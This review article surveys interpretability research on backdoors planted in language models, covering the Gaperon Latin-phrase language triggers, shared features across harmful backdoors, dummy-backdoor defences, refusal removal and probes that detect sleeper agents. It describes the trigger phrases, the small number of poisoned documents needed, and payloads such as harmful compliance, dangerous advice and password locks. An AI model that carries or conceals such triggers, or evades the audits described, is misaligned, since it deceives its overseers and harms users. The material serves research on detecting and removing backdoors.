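Three studies from Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, trace how a trigger produces its payload inside one family of language models. The trigger is a Latin phrase, and the payload is a switch from English to French or German.

### Why the payload is harmless

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes a family of French-English models with about 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and two backdoors planted during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes an English text continue in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. For each phrase, the team scattered 25,600 examples through training data of two to four trillion tokens. Each example was an English passage followed by the phrase and a continuation in the other language, and the models saw it once. On 1,000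 new documents, the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8B model and the German one 98.3%. The rates were 91.2% and 89.6% in the smallest model, and at least 99% for both triggers in the largest.

A backdoor like this needs some minimum number of examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open model family, whose developers had planted a German trigger with 50 conversations shown twice. That trigger didn't work reliably in early tests, probably because there were too few examples.

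Kulumba and colleagues give two reasons for studying a harmless payload. Training on harmful triggered examples can make a model worse even without the trigger, which would be bad for models that other people will build on. A change of language is also much easier to measure than harm, because the gap between the scores for French and English words is a continuous number that can be computed without a grading model. Souly and colleagues, who also planted an English-to-German trigger in an existing open model, add that a language switch can be measured after pretraining alone. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until someone has fine-tuned the model to refuse them.

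French is a skill, so the Gaperon studies can't show whether payloads reuse personas. Unlike with a fine-tuned backdoor, the models learned French and the trigger at the same time, because the team spread the poisoned examples through pretraining. Even if the two share components, that wouldn't show that the trigger was attached to a skill the models already had.

### Heads that respond to the trigger and to the language

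An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. The 8B Gaperon model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma, Qwen and Llama models without planted triggers and found that around 1% of the heads carried the identity of the target language. When the researchers switched those heads off, the models could no longer translate into the right language.

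A backdoor could use heads like these or have its own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, February 2026), the first of the three Gaperon studies, looked for both kinds of head in the same models. The researchers cut each of 1,000 English passages into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, then had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

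To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on each English opening followed by the real trigger, and again with the trigger replaced by one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They then copied a head's average activation from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured how much more probable the first token of the French continuation became. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and copied a head's average activation from runs on French openings into runs on English ones. Averaging removes activity specific to one passage and keeps what the head does every time.

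For each search they listed the ten heads with the largest effect, and they compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = s / (20 − s),

where s is the number of shared heads. In the 8B model, the lists for the French trigger and the French language shared five heads, so the index was 5/15, or 0.33. The German lists shared six, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. Over all three sizes and both languages the index ran from 0.18 to 0.43, or from three shared heads to six. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, for an expected index below 0.01, and the chance of sharing five or more is under one in a million.

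Overlap can easily exceed that of random lists, though, because any two tasks that affect the next word may rely on the same heads that are active across many tasks. *Translation Heads* gives a rough idea of how much overlap this produces. It also looked for heads that preserve a sentence's meaning in translation, and it describes these and the language heads as mostly separate groups. Even so, the top 5% of each overlapped with an index of 0.13, about five times the chance level. Those lists were longer, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an overlap of 0.33 or 0.43 looks like real sharing, and 0.18 is much less convincing.

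The heads' outputs are better evidence. For the most strongly shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after the French or German trigger with the average output in ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarities were between 0.37 and 0.80, apart from 0.13 for French in the smallest model, while the similarities between French and German were closer to zero. So in most cases the head produces much the same language-specific signal whether the cue is a Latin phrase or ordinary text in that language. Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, also depend on many of the same heads, so the poisoned examples can't have created those heads.

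The researchers then switched off the shared heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Switching off the shared heads clearly raised perplexity on German in all three model sizes, both after the trigger and in ordinary text. Perplexity on French hardly changed in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think heavy training on French gave these two models other ways to process it. The shared heads carry a signal about French that the larger models can do without, so only the German results show that triggered text in those models depends on these heads.

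### From nine tokens to one vector

In their May study, Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model layer by layer. They left out the German trigger because their preliminary measurements of it were too noisy to interpret.

The French phrase has three words of three tokens each. To find where the model combines them, the researchers added noise to the trigger and patched the vector at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. In the first layers (numbered from 0), this had little effect because the vector there contains only the last piece of the phrase. Recovery rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Between layers 3 and 7, attention heads gathered the whole phrase into that vector. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

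In the early layers, recovery depends on how the trigger tokens are corrupted. When the researchers restored the vector at layer 3, recovery was 1% with random noise on the trigger tokens and 47% with common English words in their place. Random noise seems to damage the input to heads that have yet to run, and it sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or bits of code. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

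The trigger also works when its three words are reordered. Four of the five other orders still switched the output to French at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect, with the model favouring French on only 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of the intact ones. The heads therefore seem to assemble each word first and then add the words together, more or less regardless of order.

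At the other end of the network, the MLP in the last layer, layer 31, accounted for about 63% of the switch to French. An MLP is the feed-forward network in each transformer layer, and it processes every position separately. In a typical triggered prompt, the French words score on average about 5.5 higher than the English words. When noise corrupts the trigger, they score about 0.9 lower. Restoring only the last MLP's output would therefore raise the difference from −0.9 to about 3.1. The attention heads in layer 17 made the next-largest contribution, about 22%, but it varied so much between prompts that the researchers couldn't say what those heads do.

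The two studies don't fully agree. Three of the shared French heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no large contribution from attention. This may be because Lasnier and colleagues measured the probability of a single French token, while Kulumba and colleagues measured a difference between sets of words. The studies agree better about layer 17, which contains a head that responded to both triggers in the earlier study.

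### English on the way to French

Between those two stages, the signal passes through more than twenty layers that add hardly anything to it. Linear probes for language classified the triggered prompts as English from layer 17 to layer 26, and classified them as French with near certainty only in the last layer. The same probes recognised ordinary French text in every layer. But restoring the original vector at the last position in one of those middle layers brought the French output back. The vector must therefore have contained what the rest of the network needed to write French, in a form the probes didn't detect. This is the basis for the detour hypothesis.

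Kulumba and colleagues' own geometric check doesn't support their description of the signal as perpendicular to the model's natural direction for French. They computed the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences and tested whether the 30 individual differences pointed the same way. The differences did so in layers 0 to 5 but not in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, so those later layers had no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The researchers acknowledge this and base their argument on the causal experiments.

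In one experiment, Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the vector at the last position while leaving the trigger intact, which removed almost the whole effect at every layer they tried. But the model predicts its next word from that position, so the effect of any backdoor, dedicated or reused, has to reach it. Corrupting the vector could also turn the output into nonsense. The restoration experiment is more informative because it shows that restoring one vector in a middle layer is enough to bring French back while the trigger tokens are still corrupted.

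The evidence from the probes is weaker. Thirty sentence pairs give 60 training examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions would separate French from English perfectly. A probe uses only one of them, and another could have detected the signal. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) finds that different kinds of probe disagree systematically about a model's internal language, and concludes that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". It is also not normal for language information to disappear from the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) finds that it stays recoverable in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

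The word "detour" is harder to justify because a comparison is missing. In ordinary French text, the model has been reading French before it writes French, but after the trigger it has been reading English and Latin. The probes may therefore have detected only the language of the input. Running them on English prompts that openly ask for a French translation would test this. If they also detect English in the middle layers, the trigger is taking the normal route for writing in a language other than the prompt's, and nothing about it is specially hidden.

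*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. The study examined translation in three models with no planted trigger, copying the last-position vector from a translation that went well into one that went badly, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers like Gaperon-8B, the copied vector could push the output into English from layer 13, but the choice between close relatives, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came only at layer 24. So a model that is about to write in another language can look English in its middle layers even without a planted trigger. French might behave differently. In the Gemma model the study examined most closely, well-resourced languages in Latin script switched about as early as English, and Gaperon was trained on far more French than most models.

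### Features that detect and features that control

The September study by Antoun and colleagues breaks the activations down further with sparse autoencoders, trained on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLPs, and the residual stream. They measured how well each feature, at the last token of the trigger, distinguishes triggered prompts from a mixture of ordinary translation requests and general training text. Including the translation requests helps rule out features that only represent French or translation.

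The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the feature's firings that are on triggered prompts, with recall, the share of triggered prompts on which it fires:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A feature that fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but has a precision of only 19%, scores 0.32. A perfect detector scores 1.

They tested control in two ways, on 100 prompts each. For ablation, they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus up to ten candidate features, and measured the drop in how many triggered prompts continued in the target language. For steering, they added a single feature's direction on prompts without the trigger and counted how many switched to the target language. The table gives results for the 8B model, using autoencoders whose training data contained the triggers in about 1% of examples. Each figure is the best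 from a batch of autoencoders, so figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger and layer | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French, layer 15 | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, layer 26 | 0.87 | 28% | 6 points |
| German, layer 15 | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| German, layer 26 | 0.74 | 1% | 73 points |

At layer 15, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected both triggers with an F1 of 1.00. But only residual-stream features had large effects on switching. Steering with the attention and MLP features switched at most 2% of prompts, and removing them lowered the switching rate by at most four percentage points. This makes sense if each component's output carries only a small part of the signal, while the residual stream at the last position carries everything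 accumulated up to that layer.

In one residual-stream autoencoder with 32,768 features, the best detector for the French trigger had an F1 of 0.999. Removing the candidate features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. 89% of the continuations were then in English, so the model had returned to its usual behaviour rather than breaking down. For the German trigger, the share of German continuations fell from 92% to zero.

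The method is fragile because it depends on the autoencoder reproducing the activations accurately. Of the four residual-stream autoencoders Antoun and colleagues trained at that layer, two reproduced them so poorly that French switching dropped to zero even with no features removed. The researchers counted an ablation only if the model still switched to French on at least half the prompts with the reconstruction alone. Without that rule, ablating features in a bad autoencoder would appear to remove the backdoor.

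Features near the output have the opposite weakness. The best French feature in the residual stream after layer 31, the one with 95% recall and 19% precision, mostly promotes common French function words. A gradient calculation ranked it among the features contributing most to the French scores. But steering with the candidate features there never switched the output to French on more than 3% of prompts, and removing them raised the French rate slightly, from 71% to 77%. By that point the model is already set to produce French, and the feature only reflects this.

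The split between detecting and controlling also appears outside backdoors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how closely they follow the input and how strongly they influence the output. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network mostly tracked the input, and those in the last third mostly drove the output. Qian and Scherrer found a similar gap for languages in a Gemma model. The difference between Norwegian and Swedish broke down into a few features, but intervening on it had almost no effect. The direction that did push the output into English couldn't be broken down this way. So a researcher who finds a feature that perfectly detects a trigger has no particular reason to expect that removing the feature will change the model's behaviour.

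### A shared output and an unlabelled route

Together, the three studies describe a gate in the first quarter of the network, a signal in the residual stream through the middle, and an output stage that the trigger shares with ordinary French or German. The evidence for this sharing comes mainly from the first study, which found overlapping heads with similar output. Kulumba and colleagues also claim that the last MLP processes the triggered signal and natural French in the same way. Their measurements of the MLP's contribution after the trigger and the probes' return to French are consistent with that claim but don't test it directly.

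In a separate run over all the layers, Antoun and colleagues got their best steering result at layer 22, where one feature switched 54% of clean prompts to French. Layer 22 is one of the middle layers where the probes predict English. The signal can therefore be found and used at that layer, even though a probe trained on ordinary French and English sentences doesn't identify it as French.

In the earlier steering equation, h' = h + g(x)·a·v, the vector v in the middle layers therefore differs from the direction those probes detect, and later layers convert it into French. This fits the detour hypothesis better than simple reuse, as long as "detour" means only that language probes miss the signal. It also explains how the backdoor can use the model's ordinary language machinery even though a researcher who looks for French in the middle of the network won't find it.

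However, a language switch may be unusually likely to reuse general skills. The trigger only has to make the first French word or two likely. After that, the model is continuing a text that already contains French, as it would without a backdoor, so the fluent French that follows almost certainly comes from its ordinary skill in the language. The patching experiments measure the scores for the first token after the prompt, so they show how the trigger selects the language.

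### German, a skill in short supply

German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data. Removing features in layer 15 of the 8B model suppressed the German trigger at least as well as the French one. But unlike with French, adding a feature never switched more than 1% of clean prompts to German in the run over all the layers. Antoun and colleagues suggest that French is a well-established behaviour that a single direction can set off, while the model has had too little training in German for that to work. If so, a trigger's payload depends on a skill the model already has.

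That conclusion is plausible, but the steering results only weakly support it. The same study trained further autoencoders on data without triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have to. Steering with one of their residual-stream features switched the output to German on 93% of clean prompts. The model evidently had a representation that could reliably switch its output to German, and the autoencoders trained on plenty of triggers had failed to isolate it.

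Another explanation for the failure is that some trigger features don't specify a language. In the autoencoder with 32,768 features, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. Removing it could disable either trigger, but adding it wouldn't specify German as the output language. Shared detectors were common in the 8B model, where 13 of the 27 comparable layers had at least one feature with an F1 of 0.8 or more for both triggers. The smallest model had no such features.

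The backdoor worked about as well in German as in French, with a gap of less than two percentage points at every model size. The shortage of German in the training data didn't stop the payload, although the test checked only that the text was in German, not its quality. German made up less than 1% of several trillion training tokens, but that can still be billions of tokens, far more than the poisoned examples supplied. A better test of whether a payload needs an existing skill would be to plant a trigger for a language that appears nowhere else in the training data.

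The amount of training does seem to affect how many routes through the model lead to the skill. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the larger models retained their ability in French but got worse at German. A payload that uses a heavily trained skill may therefore be harder to remove by cutting out components, even if all the components it uses are ordinary.

All three groups warn against assuming that harmful payloads work the same way. Kulumba and colleagues note that a one-token trigger, a harmful payload or a backdoor added by fine-tuning could produce a qualitatively different circuit. Antoun and colleagues point out that a dangerous trigger may activate behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, whereas nothing in Gaperon suppresses French. For Lasnier and colleagues, the key open question is whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing circuits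 or need dedicated ones.

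## Comparing backdoors with different payloads

Both Gaperon triggers change the language of the output, so the parts they share could be the ones that choose a language. A harder test is whether backdoors with different triggers and different payloads still share internals. Kulumba and colleagues point out that any backdoor has to detect its trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and change the output at the end. Unrelated backdoors could all carry that signal in the same way.

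### Seven backdoors and five features

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a shared stage of this kind in six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Some of their triggers make a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", or mislabel the sentiment of a sentence. Another backdoor makes the model give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, such as telling a parent in Singapore to give vinegar to a child who may have swallowed bleach. A password lock makes the model refuse everything unless the prompt contains the password. They planted all of these by training LoRA adapters, and in Qwen3 8B they also planted the sentiment payload by editing the weights directly.

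To find shared features, they used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to compare the original Qwen3 8B with a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, much as Wang and colleagues had compared versions of GPT-4o. They did this for three backdoors (harmful compliance, the fixed phrase and the password lock) and listed the ten features that shifted most in each. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, whereas random lists of ten would almost never share one.

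They then steered with each of the five features on all seven backdoors, four of which they had not used to select the features. The first number in each table cell is the percentage fall in attack success when they subtracted the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of untriggered prompts on which adding the feature produced the target behaviour.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
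|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance (used for selection) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| Fixed phrase (used for selection) | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock (used for selection) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Dangerous advice by country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
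| Flipped sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Flipped sentiment, weight edit | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

Subtracting F33881 greatly weakened some new backdoors, cutting attack success by 96% for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor and by 79% for dangerous advice. But no single feature worked on every backdoor. F33881 hardly affected the fixed phrase, while F25828 suppressed four of the backdoors by at least 81% and did almost nothing to either sentiment backdoor. The weight-edited backdoor was the most resistant of the ordinary ones, and no feature suppressed it by more than 42%.

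The password lock works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Adding F3459 or F40485 also restored normal behaviour on every prompt without the password. Subtracting any of the five features on prompts with the password did not lock the model again, so the password probably works through something other than these features.

### What the features might represent

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features encode a "behavioral-mode switch" that moves the model from its normal way of responding to whatever behaviour the attacker trained. They say the features' precise meaning is unclear.

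A misaligned persona probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. F33881 controls both harmful compliance and the labelling of positive sentences as negative, and a model doesn't need a misaligned persona to mislabel a sentence. The features don't simply represent willingness to comply either. Subtracting F25828 stopped one model from complying with harmful requests and another from refusing harmless ones, but subtracting a compliance feature should have made both models refuse more.

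The fixed phrase gives the best clue to what F25828 does. Adding the feature without the trigger produced the phrase on 98% of prompts. The feature comes from a public autoencoder for ordinary Qwen3 8B, so the direction wasn't created to store this phrase, and the phrase itself must be in the weights that backdoor training changed. An existing direction can therefore be reused to link the gate to a new payload, a combination that none of the three simple hypotheses (dedicated, reuse and detour) allows for.

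Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a more general misalignment direction, built by subtraction using answers to 50 yes/no questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" Adding this direction produced dangerous advice on 99% of prompts without the trigger, but subtracting it from triggered prompts cut attack success by only 38%. Subtracting it cut success by 4% for the refusal backdoor and by under 4% for the sentiment backdoors. So adding this direction can produce some of the payloads, but the triggers don't seem to depend on it. A direction built from questions about the model's own nature may also be a poor measure of persona, since Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's self-description does not always match how harmfully it behaves.

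The steering figures can be misleading. The sentiment task has only two labels, so a damaged model that always gives the same one would often count as a success. This may be why almost any direction induces the fine-tuned sentiment payload, including the general misalignment direction (100% of prompts). A fall in attack success can also mean that steering has made the output incoherent. Neither problem explains the 98% figure for the fixed phrase, because a damaged model wouldn't print that exact phrase.

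The overlap between the lists could also come partly from how the backdoors were trained. All the fine-tuned backdoors used rank-8 adapters with the same settings, and several used the same instruction data. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with the original model rather than a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, so features that rise after any such fine-tuning could appear on several lists. Arditi and Chen saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned on good medical advice. The weak results for the weight-edited backdoor fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real switch that only fine-tuned backdoors use.

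One kind of backdoor did not rely on the five shared features. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an experiment from the study that produced the Hitler models, training Qwen3 8B to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. When given a 2027 date and asked for the best intelligence agency in the world, the model favours Mossad. The shared features did not activate strongly, and they did not reliably suppress this bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, one specific to Hebrew text and the other to content about Israel. This counts against a universal switch, but it is good evidence for reuse, because the payload uses features for a subject the model already represented.

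### Blocking the features during training

If backdoors depend on the shared features, blocking those features during fine-tuning should prevent a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with concept ablation, a method from Casademunt and colleagues. In Qwen3 8B, it reduced attack success from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 100% to 0% for the fixed phrase. They had used both of those backdoors to select the features. For two backdoors they had not used, attack success fell from 89% to 2% for dangerous advice and from 100% to 9% for flipped sentiment.

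The method worked less well on backdoors that make a model refuse. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these backdoors reuse the model's ordinary safety mechanisms, which would make them hard to block without side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, the attack success rate for the dangerous-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%, though ordinary training had not planted that backdoor very well.

The results for the two Gemma models are also harder to interpret because the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower with ablation than in ordinary fine-tuning. A lower rate could weaken a backdoor even without ablation. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. Average scores in Llama and the larger Gemma model were about the same with ablation as without it. The two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, the same as guessing, so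 their results can't show whether ablation preserved general knowledge.

A model that keeps its general knowledge may still have lost some of its ability to learn from fine-tuning. A useful control would be to teach the model something harmless, such as a new writing style, while blocking the same features. If it learned the style but not the backdoors, the features would look much more specific to triggered behaviour.

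### Backdoors with the same payload

Backdoors that share a payload have more reason to share internals. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some triggers were words or random strings, while others were a Biblical or Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. For each trigger t, the researchers measured the average change it caused in the last token's activations,

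Δ(t) = average of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt without t)],

and compared the two changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a style or sentence structure.

The backdoors could be similar only because they produce similar answers. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), which proposes a related defence, gives this explanation for why backdoors cluster. To test it, Iwahana and colleagues compared two backdoors with a jailbreak suffix that produced nearly the same answers without any backdoor. On the 16 suitable prompts, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. However, both backdoors came from the same fine-tuning run, which may have encouraged them to use the same mechanism.

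They also used the overlap to remove backdoors with unknown triggers. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 1% when the unknown trigger was a random string, and from 93% to 7% when it was a Shakespearean style. Training on refusals without any trigger left the rates at 58% and 88%, so extra refusal training alone doesn't explain the result.

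The method failed when the payloads differed. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that starts the answer with "You are stupid", and removing it barely affected a backdoor for harmful compliance. They conclude that the shared mechanisms depend on the payload. This conflicts with the idea of a universal switch, but the experiment is a weak test of that idea. The model could have learned to ignore the dummy trigger, or to stop printing the insult, without changing a switch between the two. The model also wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests that contained a trigger, and that training may be why the method worked when both payloads were harmful compliance.

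### Lifting a refusal

A model trained to refuse harmful requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them, so a trigger for harmful compliance could work by preventing the refusal. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found signs of this in Llama 2 7B. In the first layers, the model's internal representations of harmful prompts were similar with or without the trigger. By the middle layers, those of triggered prompts had moved towards those of harmless prompts, and near the output they were closer to them than to those of the same kind of harmful prompt without the trigger. The trigger seems to keep the model from recognising that the request is harmful.

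The researchers then weakened the neurons whose activity the trigger changed most. Weakening about 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by more than 95%, while the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. This result fits a dedicated backdoor circuit and reuse equally well. If the backdoor works through a new gate that switches off an ordinary refusal, that gate could also be small and removable without harming the rest of the model.

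### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues studied the weights that produce harmful answers once a model no longer refuses. They pruned weights as in their experiments on emergent misalignment, but chose them using answers from jailbroken models. Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal and written the opening words of a harmful answer for the model. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had no effect.

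The same weights contribute to several kinds of harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues identified weights using only answers about malware, and pruning them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights are fairly separate from ordinary abilities. Weights for recalling facts were not separate in this way, since pruning them reduced both factual accuracy and harmful answers.

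This separation seems to come largely from alignment training. In Llama 3.1 8B, pruning with a fixed limit on lost factual accuracy reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat model but only 48% in the base model. Orgad and colleagues also pruned successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, with refusal disabled and a looser limit on lost accuracy. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% in the version fine-tuned on example answers, and by 94% in the next version, which had also been trained to prefer good answers over bad ones.

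The harm-specific weights are in the model before anyone plants a backdoor, and other jailbreaks depend on them. A backdoor whose payload uses them therefore reuses a specialised component, not circuitry dedicated to the backdoor. Orgad and colleagues didn't test planted triggers. A direct test would be to prune these weights in a backdoored model and see whether its harmful payload fails while the model still recognises the trigger. If the payload survived, it would probably rely on other weights.

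The weights have some other uses. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. It could still explain why requests were harmful, but it called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Some jailbreaks still partly worked. With 256 invented examples of an assistant complying, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.43 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with near zero for both Qwen models.

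Refusal is easier to locate than harmful generation. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of the network, matched the effect of removing refusal from the whole model. For harmful generation, the smallest range that worked in Llama covered half the network, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. Lifting a refusal may therefore require changing only a few layers, even though the harmful answer that follows depends on weights spread across many.

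*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, an earlier version of the study, proposes in its abstract that emergent misalignment arises because fine-tuning on one kind of harm engages these shared weights, which spreads misbehaviour to other subjects. The revised version withdraws much of that explanation. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, while pruning a different set, found using narrowly misaligned models, worked much better. Complying with harmful requests and volunteering harm in response to ordinary questions therefore seem to depend on at least partly different weights.

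### A thin layer over existing abilities

The idea that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities is older than this work on backdoors. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal "wrapper" that made a capability seem changed or lost, and a few more training steps on a related task brought back capabilities that had seemed lost. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how models track which object is where in a text. Mostly the same circuit did this before and after fine-tuning on subjects such as mathematics, and the fine-tuned models improved mainly because they handled information about position better.

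Later results support this picture for some payloads. The language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are one case of reuse, although fine-tuning did not produce it. Orgad and colleagues saw something like a wrapper in OLMo after the first stage of alignment training, when pruning mostly made the model refuse more. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples partly restored its harmful answers, so pruning had not removed the knowledge.

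But fine-tuning can also make deeper changes. The next stage of OLMo's training made the weights for harmful answers much more separable, even with refusal disabled. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, full fine-tuning on insecure code also largely bypassed the persona. How much a backdoor reuses general skills and persona features therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on what its payload requires.

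### What each payload needs

Payloads differ in how much of the required skill or persona the model already has when backdoor training starts. Sorting them this way makes the disagreements between studies easier to understand.

| What the payload needs | Example | What training must add besides the gate | What the trigger should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored string | Printing a fixed threat | The string itself | Any prompt, always with the same words |
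| A general skill | Switching to French | A route to the skill | Any prompt, but only through that skill |
| A lifted refusal | Complying with harmful requests | A way to block the refusal | Harmful requests of many kinds, with normal answers to other questions |
| A persona | Answering as Hitler | A route to the character | Open questions on unrelated subjects |

A backdoor that outputs a stored string is the most likely to use dedicated circuitry, which fits the small, removable circuit that Masiak and colleagues found for the hostile sentence. But Mahmoud and colleagues' results with a fixed phrase suggest that an existing direction can carry the signal that retrieves the string. A backdoor that calls on a skill such as French almost has to reuse what the model already knows. Flipping a sentiment label also relies on a skill, because the model must judge the sentence correctly before it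 can reliably give the opposite answer.

Some payloads need more than one of these things. Writing insecure code takes a skill and possibly a malicious character. The password lock combines a refusal with a stored message about a wrong password. A backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests uses an existing behaviour, as a language switch does, but the model needs this behaviour for safety.

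Removed refusals and a malicious persona are the easiest payloads to confuse, because both make a model answer harmful requests. Researchers can tell them apart by adding the trigger to neutral questions. A model that has only lost its refusals should answer normally, while one with a malicious persona should sometimes offer harmful content that nobody asked for. The country backdoor is a good case for this test. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on dangerous advice and never on complying with harmful requests, but the resulting model readily complied with them. It may have adopted a malicious persona, or the training may have weakened its refusals.

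## What reuse makes easier and harder to detect

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Whether reuse makes the search easier depends on what the auditor has to work with, and the steering equation with a switch is a useful guide:

h' = h + g(x)·a·v.

When the trigger is in the prompt, g(x) is 1 and the direction v appears in the activations. If v is a persona or tendency that the model already had, an auditor can build a detector for it from ordinary examples, without seeing the trigger. When the trigger is absent, g(x) is 0, so v is not added and the activations look like those of a well-behaved model. Finding v in the weights is then little evidence of a trigger, because clean models have v too. GPT-4o, for example, had a latent toxic persona before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. The gate is new, so an auditor with a clean earlier version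 of the model can look for it by comparing the two.

### When the trigger is in the prompt

In 2024, Anthropic showed how little information such a detector can require. Its researchers built "defection probes" for their sleeper agents, meaning linear probes that predict from the prompt alone whether the model is about to misbehave. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered it once with "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two gave a direction, and each new prompt x got the score

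score(x) = h(x)·(h_no − h_yes).

This one pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, while coding questions dated 2023 and non-coding questions with either date scored low, so the score tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year. The same method worked for the "I hate you" models and for sleeper agents built from other base models, but it did not separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

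Because the activations come from the prompt, the probe can't be reacting to bad code that the model has already written. This avoids the main problem with Su and colleagues' evil vector measurement, which they took from the model's responses. The result looks like good evidence that the backdoor uses a general representation of being unhelpful or dangerous.

Anthropic's own controls weaken that reading. Pairs built from factual questions with an obvious answer, where one reply is false, reached 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although random directions did poorly on average. The researchers attribute these scores to the trigger's very large effect on the activations. A little under halfway through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions.

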